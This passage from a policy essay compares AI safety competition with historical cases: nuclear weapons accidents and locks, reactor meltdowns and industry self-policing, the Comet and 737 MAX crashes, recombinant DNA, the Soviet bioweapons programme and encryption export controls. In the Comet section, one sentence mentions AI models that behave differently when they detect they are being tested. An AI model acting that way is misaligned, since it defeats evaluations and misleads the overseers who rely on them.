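Fear of a surprise missile attack also affected safety. From the late 1950s the Air Force kept some B-52 bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs, so that an attack on its airfields could not destroy every bomber. On 24 January 1961 one of these planes broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. As it fell, one bomb went through most of the steps needed to explode. A weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The Soviet ICBM force that had helped to justify these flights consisted of at most four launchers.

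In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover a third bomb from the sea. The defence secretary wanted to end the airborne alert flights, but military commanders objected, and they agreed to use fewer planes. Two years later a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule, in Greenland, contaminating the area. The Air Force then stopped carrying nuclear weapons on airborne alert flights.

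Thule was a particularly dangerous place for an accident because the base had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If a bomb had exploded there, American commanders might have lost contact with the radar and concluded that an attack had begun.

The end of the flights is only partial evidence that accidents persuade competitors to be careful. The United States continued the flights after Goldsboro and only reduced them after Palomares. By 1968 it had hundreds of missiles in underground silos and submarines that a surprise attack could not easily destroy, so giving up airborne alert weakened its position much less than it would have in 1961. Whatever the accident record, competitors can adopt a safety measure much more easily when it does little to weaken their position in the race.

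### Locks on the weapons

Military commanders also resisted electronic locks, known as permissive action links, which stop anyone without a code from arming a weapon. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The locks were meant to keep weapons from working without a president's order, but many officers feared that a lock would jam or the code would arrive too late when a president did order their use.

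The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, resisted coded controls for longer and adopted them mainly in the 1970s. Submarines got comparable controls only in the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, an inspector who checked only whether a missile had a lock would have missed the problem. Counting AI companies' published safety policies could miss similar problems.

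The delay fits the claim that rivalry weakens safety. But the locks eventually spread without visibly weakening deterrence, so the officers had probably overestimated how much the locks would weaken it.

American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to warn each other at once of any accident that risked a nuclear explosion and to keep improving their own safeguards. They did this while building thousands more warheads. Governments can therefore compete fiercely and still cooperate on safety, as Trump and Xi did when they agreed on an AI incident hotline.

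Such cooperation is harder with AI in one respect. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably may also make it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Sharing accident reports or ways to prevent model theft avoids most of that problem.

The comparison is also weak because different actors control the two technologies. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments build and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies drive AI and may find that safety conflicts with profit. He also expects much of AI to be fairly easy to copy. Washington and Moscow could each order their own forces to fit locks to their nuclear weapons, but governments today would have to bind competing companies and perhaps also people who have downloaded a model.

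### Three reactor accidents

Nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for how a failure affects later use, since companies sell electricity as they sell AI services. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut until 1985. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, and a tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011.

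| Accident | Other reactors at the site | Reactors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Undamaged twin idle for over six years | No permits for new American reactors for about three decades |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Three kept running, the last until 2000 | Italy closed its last reactors by 1990 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | All closed for good | Japan, which had 54 reactors, idled its whole fleet; Germany closed eight of its 17 within months |

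Reactions to nuclear accidents depended heavily on politics, and the country that suffered the worst one was among the least inclined to give up nuclear power. Japan had restarted only 14 reactors by the end of 2024. Germany switched off its last three in 2023, a decision that Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets but calls irreversible because demolition has gone too far, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. Russia, by contrast, still runs eight reactors of the Chernobyl type.

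Research by Nancy Qian and two colleagues supports this. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), which summarizes the project, reports that Chernobyl slowed the worldwide growth of nuclear power mainly by lengthening construction delays in democracies. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian takes as evidence of lobbying by rival energy producers. The delays also kept older, less safe plants in use for longer. Public reaction to an accident can therefore make an industry more dangerous for a time if it blocks the replacement of old equipment.

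These cases are stronger evidence than anything in AI's short history that one operator's failure can strand other operators' assets. Japanese companies with no connection to Fukushima owned reactors that earned nothing for years. They still had to maintain the reactors, and electricity companies had to buy imported fuel to replace the lost power.

### Orders had collapsed before 1979

The American case is weaker than it looks, because the industry was already in serious trouble before the accident. American electricity companies ordered 253 reactors, then cancelled 71 before construction and abandoned another 50 during it, or 48% in all, according to a count by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear cited in the Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out in *Three Mile Island* that about 40% of cancellations came before the accident.

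*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey), an earlier article by the same two researchers, sets out the causes in more detail. Until the early 1970s, electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Companies that had ordered plants for the faster growth ended up with far too many. They normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20%, which is ruinous for a project that needs billions of dollars years before it earns anything.

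Every reactor that American companies ordered after 1973 was later cancelled. The last order came in 1978, so the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 can't be why orders stopped. It could have discouraged a recovery in the 1980s and delayed plants under construction, and Koomey accepts that it caused some delays. DIW Berlin dates the worldwide decline in new construction to 1975.

Other researchers blame the accident much more. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that it halted the growth of the American fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would have avoided 2.3 million early deaths. They start from the government's goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, which is a poor guide to what companies would have built without the accident, since companies were cancelling orders years before it. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout*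 (2024) draws on Qian's project to argue that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States. Nobody had ordered a new reactor there for eight years by then, so the disaster can at most have hurt projects that companies had already begun.

In nuclear power, as with Cruise's robotaxis, an accident did the most damage to a business that was already losing money. Demand for AI is growing fast, which makes a similar collapse less likely. But the electricity companies also expected demand to keep doubling, and AI companies' spending commitments depend on the same kind of forecast.

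### Did regulation price reactors out?

Defenders of nuclear power often reply that safety rules caused the high costs. If so, nuclear power supports the first step of the race argument, that safety rules slow an industry down. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) makes the defenders' case well. Between 1971 and 1978, the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design rose from 21 to 143. Regulators applied many changes to plants already under construction, so workers had to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings. Workers surveyed in 1980 lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, and almost six to redoing work.

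The evidence on costs at American plants is more mixed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that for a standard design, 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. It also found that interference from safety inspections and procedures accounted for about 30% of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in, between 1976 and 2017. Design changes accounted for roughly another 30%, and the rest came from falling productivity for other reasons, such as poor management of supplies.

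The Institute for Progress misreports this result as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988. The figure covers only the direct cost of one building, which made up 3% to 4% of a plant's cost. It also isn't an upper limit on the effect of regulation, because some of the design changes also had safety aims. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, which is further evidence that politics mattered.

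Comparing countries is another way to separate the effect of rules on costs from the effect of technology. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their finding that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell steadily in South Korea. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. Two of the three researchers worked for the institute, which supports nuclear power.

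In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. This omission hides much of the cost of delay. Suppose a reactor has an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt, spent at a steady rate, and interest is 10% a year. The true cost is about $6,500 per kilowatt if construction takes five years and about $9,700 if it takes 12. Koomey and colleagues added that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs had clearly fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit.

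China has since provided a second case. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed fairly stable. Chinese companies usually finish a reactor in five to six years, about half the time American or French companies take. Liu and colleagues credit domestic suppliers, cheap state loans, good project management and stable regulation.

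China's low costs don't prove that its rules are equally strict. New Paradigms Forum, a critic of Beijing, argues that the industry has grown too fast for its regulators. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that a 2012 scandal over the certification of reactor parts delayed several South Korean plants. But France's costs rose even though it had no major accident, and China's stayed low while it was adding safety features after Fukushima. The amount of safety alone is therefore a poor predictor of cost. Changing the requirements partway through a project seems to do far more harm than setting demanding ones at the start.

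AI developers are less exposed to changes in safety requirements than reactor builders, because a company can rerun a test on a model in weeks, while a reactor builder may have to demolish a wall. Data centres are more like reactors, so a government that wants their owners to protect model weights should specify the protection before construction starts.

### Hostages of each other

After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran American reactors decided they could no longer ignore one another's safety. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Each company feared that an accident at the worst-run plant would turn the public against all of them. When losses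 are shared in this way, individual firms spend too little on safety.

INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to each site about every two years. They watch operators at work for roughly two weeks and give the plant a grade. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn them at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums. INPO also collects reports of minor faults and near misses so one plant can fix a problem another has found.

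Peer pressure had limits. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its two top executives soon left. INPO could judge management in a way that government inspectors rarely did, but its advice had much more influence once the regulator had shut the plant.

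American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and about 92% in recent years. A reactor now generates 64% more electricity than it did in 1980. Emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year to fewer than one by the late 1990s. A well-maintained plant breaks down less often, so safety and income rose together, as the complements argument predicts.

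It is uncertain how much of this INPO achieved. Every plant joined, so there is no comparison group, and federal rules and enforcement also grew stricter after 1979, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes. Some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that selling reactors to companies in competitive electricity markets raised the reactors' output by about 10%. The system also failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and federal inspectors had missed.

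The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 also promised to meet and set safety standards. But most electricity companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by admitting mistakes to one another, whereas AI developers compete directly. The accord also has no equivalent of the regulator that shut Peach Bottom.

All American reactor owners must also help pay for an accident at any one plant if it costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Under the law, which Congress amended in 1975, an owner's share can now exceed $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct interest in how the others run their plants. A similar rule for frontier AI developers would have made Anthropic and Google liable for part of the damage if OpenAI's agents had done serious harm, which would have given them a strong reason to ask for inspections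 beforehand.

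## Aircraft, genetic engineering and encryption

American airlines in the mid-1920s had no liability insurance, and industry leaders asked the federal government to regulate the industry. Seventy years later, American software companies asked the government to lift encryption rules that cost them sales abroad. Genetic engineering has examples of both support for regulation and opposition to it. The four questions about nuclear technology, on the rival, safety, later use and the likeness to AI, help explain these differences.

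### Aircraft makers who wanted rules

*Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an industry with inadequate planes, a sceptical public and almost no airports or marked air routes. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Charles Downs, who wrote the paper, thinks this was not quite accurate, since manufacturers distrusted one another and rarely agreed on anything. But according to today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), industry leaders urged President Calvin Coolidge to act because they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal help.

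Opponents of the Air Commerce Act feared it would take power from the states, give too much to Hoover and cost too much. Coolidge signed it in May 1926. The Commerce Department began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy and investigating accidents. It also had to set up air routes and the beacons that guided planes along them. The first safety rules included medical examinations for pilots, according to EBSCO's *Air Commerce Act Creates a Federal Airways System*.

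Coolidge's advisory board reported that Europe led the United States in passenger and cargo flights, and blamed the lack of American airports and air routes. It did not recommend leaving pilots unlicensed as a way to catch up. American airlines carried roughly 6,000 passengers in 1926 and nearly 400,000 in 1930, and passenger deaths per mile flown fell by more than half over the following decade.

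The Act doesn't explain all of this growth. Congress had begun subsidising private airmail routes in 1925, Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying popular, and engineers were building much better planes. The Act also provided beacons and weather reports as well as rules, so it is hard to tell which of them attracted investors. Still, the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* supports the view that companies wanted the safety standards themselves, because they feared that unregulated planes and pilots would cause a disaster.

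The department had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated aviation, and investigated crashes that its own beacons might have helped cause. It took years for Congress to give accident investigation to an independent body. CAISI has a similar conflict because it tests American AI models and also defends American companies against foreign rules.

### The Comet

After the Second World War, British officials hoped to use their country's lead in jet engines to break America's hold on airliner sales, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The manufacturer de Havilland won the race to offer the first jet service when its Comet began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707.

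The rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its normal pressure without permanent damage, but De Havilland tested it to twice the normal pressure. Engineers believed that a cabin that passed this test would also resist metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), nobody realised until about mid-1952 that pressurised cabins needed further precautions against fatigue.

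In the summer of 1953, with Comets already in service, De Havilland pressurised a test cabin about 16,000 times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The planes were supposed to last for 10,000 flights, but the result was falsely reassuring because the company had used the same cabin for earlier tests at double pressure. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the overload had changed the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not been overloaded in this way. One broke up near the island of Elba in January 1954 after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing 35 people, and another near Naples in April after 900, killing 21.

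The British authorities made their worst decision between those two crashes, when they let the Comet fly again before investigators knew why the first plane had crashed. The Comets had stopped flying after Elba while de Havilland modified every part it thought might have failed, which did not include the cabin walls. The minister let flights resume on 23 March, and the Naples crash came 16 days later. Commercial and national pride may have hurried the decision, but officials also seem to have believed that the modifications had solved the problem, and the inquiry found no negligence.

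De Havilland took two or three months to pressurise its test cabin 16,000 times. An ordinary Comet that investigators later tested in a water tank failed after about 3,000 pressurisations, including those on its real flights. At de Havilland's pace, a better test, using an unused cabin, could have revealed the weakness in roughly two weeks. Instead, the Comet was out of passenger service for four years. BOAC, the state airline that flew it, had to close its South American routes, which cost $280,000 a week in passenger revenue, according to Time.

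The Comet returned in October 1958, the same month the 707 entered service. Boeing went on to build about 1,000 planes of the 707 family, and de Havilland built 114 Comets of all types. The grounding doesn't fully explain the gap in sales. Boeing's president had been thinking about a commercial jet since about 1947, and the company tried to sell one to Pan American in August 1949, according to Fortune (1957). The first Comets had only 36 seats, so a larger American jet might well have outsold them anyway. But because of the grounding, de Havilland lost most of the time in which it had no competitor.

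Its competitors learned from accidents they had not suffered. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to test for fatigue on a cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. AI testers face a similar problem when the model they examine differs from the one customers use, or behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested, so a company can exceed every requirement and still draw the wrong conclusions from its tests.

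### The 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was in a race with its European competitor, Airbus, which had just launched the A320neo with new engines that were meant to use up to 15% less fuel. In January the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a new plane later in the decade was probably the right answer. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines.

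Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737 rather than design a new plane because of a real competitor, which it had at first underestimated. One analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the software could act on a reading from a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know it existed. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds.

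A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. As with the Comet, the authorities let the planes keep flying after the first crash. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

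Regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, according to Fortune (2021). By January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost $18.6 billion and had made its first annual loss since 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997* (2020). It delivered 380 aircraft in 2019, down from 806 in 2018, while Airbus delivered a record 863, according to AVweb's *Boeing*. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay another $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge, though it had already set aside much of that sum for airlines.

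The expected cost of the crisis was more than twice the $7 billion that Boeing had saved by not designing a new plane. Making the software compare both of the plane's sensors, as the repaired version does, would have cost even less than a new design. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required the training. That gave Boeing a direct financial reason to make the new software sound unimportant.

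Critics dispute how much of this Airbus caused. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* calls the committee's finding about competitive pressure its most glaring error and complains that it relied on general newspapers. The committee's account, written by Democratic staff, also blames a change in Boeing's culture after a 1997 merger. The public record clearly supports the claim that competition led Boeing to update an old plane. It is less certain that competition led engineers to rely on one sensor, since a company without a rival might have done the same to save money.

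The case suggests that having a regulator is not enough. Before the second crash, FAA staff concluded in a draft review that Boeing had complied with the rules. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, some of whom failed to pass on their concerns. An AI law that let developers choose and supervise their own evaluators could fail in the same way.

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, so American approval was no longer enough to keep Boeing's main product in service. This weakens the argument that light rules help a country win, because a lenient home regulator can't guarantee an exporter access to foreign markets.

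### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk.

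As far as anyone knows, no one broke the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had to publish the result to get any credit. None of these conditions applies to frontier AI, where companies keep their best methods secret and make money from a model without publishing anything about it.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment. It began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. American regulators thus reduced a precaution once it had served its purpose, which the blogger Rohit Krishnan thinks they rarely do.

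The rules did help decide who won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for work with human genes. The experiment failed after rat DNA contaminated the samples. The start-up Genentech and its partners instead built the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and announced their success that September. People who worry about the burden of rules would predict this result, since the rules delayed one competitor more than the other. But both competitors were American, and patients got the insulin in 1982.

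The American industry grew quickly under the guidelines. By 1999 it had more than 1,200 companies and several times the revenue of Europe's. The guidelines formally bound only researchers with federal funding, but companies generally followed them, partly to discourage Congress from passing a stricter law. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months and then passed its own ordinance. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Some people in the industry credit the clear local rules, although the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably mattered more.

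In Germany, having no law on genetic engineering turned out to delay production much more than having a strict one. The chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin from modified bacteria near Frankfurt. In 1989 a court stopped the project because no law specifically allowed such factories. Parliament passed one the next year, but the factory did not start production until 1998, sixteen years after the same kind of insulin went on sale in the United States.

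The Asilomar pause lasted only about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment and came before the technology had earned any money, so it doesn't prove that a pause has no drawbacks. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. A pause in the riskiest AI research would differ from this case because large investments already depend on that research.

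### Jesse Gelsinger and modified crops

A death in 1999 hurt the whole field of gene therapy, which treats disease by giving patients working copies of a gene. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. He volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died four days after doctors infused him with a modified virus. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys that received a similar treatment.

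The head of the university's gene therapy institute had founded a company with a stake in the research, so commercial ambition may have weakened safety. The problem extended beyond this university. After the death, researchers sent the NIH reports of 691 serious adverse events in trials that used similar viruses. They had reported only 39 of these immediately, as they should have done for all of them.

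The FDA suspended the university's trials, investors lost interest, and the agency did not approve a gene therapy until 2017. The death can't explain the whole delay. A panel advising the NIH had warned in 1995 that researchers were overselling weak results, and from 2002 the treatment in a French trial caused leukaemia in several children. The viruses also needed years of improvement. As with Cruise's robotaxis, the accident happened before the technology was making money, but in gene therapy, competitors with better safety records suffered too.

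Europe resisted genetically modified crops even though no accident with them had occurred. American ships brought modified soybeans to Europe in 1996. That year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of saying beef was safe. Many Europeans stopped believing official statements about food. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops, and American farm groups complained of losing about $300 million a year in maize sales.

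Evidence that the crops were safe did little to change this. In 2010 the European Commission summarized more than 130 research projects spanning 25 years and concluded that genetically modified organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants. When the European Union let member states opt out of growing them in 2015, more than half did so in all or part of their territory. European farmers still grew only one modified crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain.

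The complements argument depends on safety work producing trust, and for genetically modified crops it didn't, partly because shoppers gained little from them. Modified maize saved farmers money, but it looked and tasted the same, so shoppers were asked to accept an unfamiliar risk for no visible benefit. Diabetics readily accepted insulin from modified bacteria because they needed it. People who use AI products every day are more like the diabetics, while people who live next to a data centre are more like the shoppers.

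### The secret Soviet programme

Biological weapons are the best historical case for people who fear that a rival will exploit restraint. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Within two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug maker. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and used new genetic techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

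For years, Western governments knew very little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible for the outbreak.

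Anyone who proposes an unverified AI treaty has to explain why it would not end the same way. The Soviet Union signed the agreement, helped administer it, and broke it on an enormous scale for almost two decades. The two governments were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles at the time, so good relations in other areas did not prevent the violations.

The case also supports the other side in one respect. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had kept a secret programme of their own. They were wrong, but the United States had no way to prove that it had given up its weapons, so its restraint did not reassure the people it most needed to reassure. Inspections would have exposed the Soviet programme and also protected the United States by showing that it had kept its promise.

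The United States also lost little by stopping its biological weapons programme. It kept its nuclear weapons, which deterred a biological attack, and continued research on vaccines. The Soviet programme gave Moscow no advantage that it ever used, and the people it is known to have killed were mostly Soviet citizens. Giving up AI would be riskier if AI can give one country a decisive advantage, because no other weapon would make up for the loss. A country that only tests its models before release gives up nothing, so it risks less than the United States did.

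Inspectors may find a large data centre more easily than a biological weapons plant, because the data centre uses as much electricity as a city, while a fermenter for anthrax fits inside an ordinary building and looks much like one for vaccines. But they may find it harder to check how the data centre is used, since seeing the building doesn't reveal what the chips inside it are training. Governments tried to add inspections to the biological weapons convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of American drug companies. AI developers would probably raise both objections.

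### Encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The American government long classed strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In the early 1990s companies could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

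Netscape therefore sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and offered a weaker version abroad. Companies complained that foreign customers would buy from someone else. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company heads, warned in 1995 that the industry could be losing $60 billion a year in sales by 2000. The estimate came from businesses that wanted the controls lifted, and it assumed that customers would refuse whole computer systems because of weak encryption.

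The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the question more independently in 1996. Its committee, which included former intelligence officials, could find no reliable total for lost sales but thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum, a small fraction of the industry's figure. The committee still concluded that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, and recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them.

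While the United States restricted encryption exports, foreign companies developed their own products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. In December 1999 the American company VeriSign paid about $575 million for Thawte, a South African start-up that had sold secure web software to customers American firms could not fully serve. In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export encryption of almost any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

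The export controls on encryption were a security restriction that hurt competitiveness. American officials had misjudged how easily foreigners could supply equivalent products. The first step in the race argument, that rules slow the companies that obey them, is therefore sometimes true. However, the damage was far too small to end the country's lead in software, which American companies continued to dominate throughout the 1990s.

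The longest-lasting damage was to security. Programmers had built the weak export versions into the software that secures websites, and many servers still accepted them 15 years after the rules changed. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could trick both computers into using an old export-grade key, then break the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of secured websites were vulnerable at first, including those of the White House and the National Security Agency. Researchers found a related flaw, Logjam, two months later.

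The rule had made Americans less safe to make foreigners easier to spy on, which is quite different from requiring a company to look for faults. A closer AI equivalent would be a law that forced developers to leave a backdoor in their models for the police, which thieves could also find. Export controls on chips share the aim of the encryption controls, but a rival can't copy a chip factory as easily as a mathematical method, so the failure of the encryption controls is weak evidence about chip controls.

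### Why the outcomes differed

Four features explain most of the differences between these cases.

| Case | Visible accident | Who bore the loss | Effect of the rules on the product | Could outsiders check rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early airlines | Many crashes | Passengers and airlines | Safer and easier to sell | Yes |
| Comet and 737 MAX | Crashes within months of each other | Passengers, then the maker and its customers | Safer after redesign | Yes |
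| Recombinant DNA | None | Nobody | Little change, but more public acceptance | Mostly, through publication |
| Gene therapy | One death, then leukaemia cases | Patients, then the whole field | Better-run trials | Mostly, through regulators |
| Modified crops in Europe | None | Farmers and seed companies | No benefit that shoppers noticed | Yes |
| Biological weapons | One, which officials covered up | Soviet citizens | None, since the treaty banned the product | No |
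| Encryption | None until 2015 | Exporters, then users everywhere | Weaker | Yes, foreign products were on sale |

The best guide to whether a rule helped or hurt an industry is how it changed the product. Passengers and insurers wanted licensed pilots and certified planes, but no customer wanted weak encryption. The Porter hypothesis therefore applies only to rules that improve something customers value. For most AI developers, protection against model theft meets that condition, but tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons mostly don't.

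Accidents do the most to improve safety when the company that caused them bears the losses. Boeing lost billions within a year, so it had a strong reason to fix its software. The officials who weakened encryption faced no penalty when the flaws came to light, and most had left office long before. An AI failure that appears years after release, or that hurts people who can't trace it to a particular model, would be more like the encryption case than the Boeing one.

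Genetically modified crops lost public trust without a visible accident, and even a visible accident doesn't always change a dangerous practice straight away. With both the Comet and the MAX, change came only after a second crash. After the first, the authorities had a plausible explanation and a valuable national product to protect. AI regulators would face the same temptation to keep a product in use after a first serious incident, with the added argument that stopping a model would help China.

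Whether outsiders can check a rival's compliance matters little for a domestic rule, since the United States could license its pilots whatever other countries did. It matters a great deal for an agreement to give something up, and the convention on biological weapons failed because outsiders could not check compliance. The Soviet weapons programme is therefore poor evidence against a domestic testing law, and Asilomar is poor evidence for an unverified treaty with China.

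These few cases were chosen because they differ, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. They also differ in several ways at once. Aviation had visible accidents, losses that fell on the companies, and rules that improved the product, and nobody can tell from its history which of the three were necessary. Frontier AI currently has few publicly visible deadly accidents, its losses fall largely on outsiders, and rivals can count one another's data centres but can't inspect one another's models.
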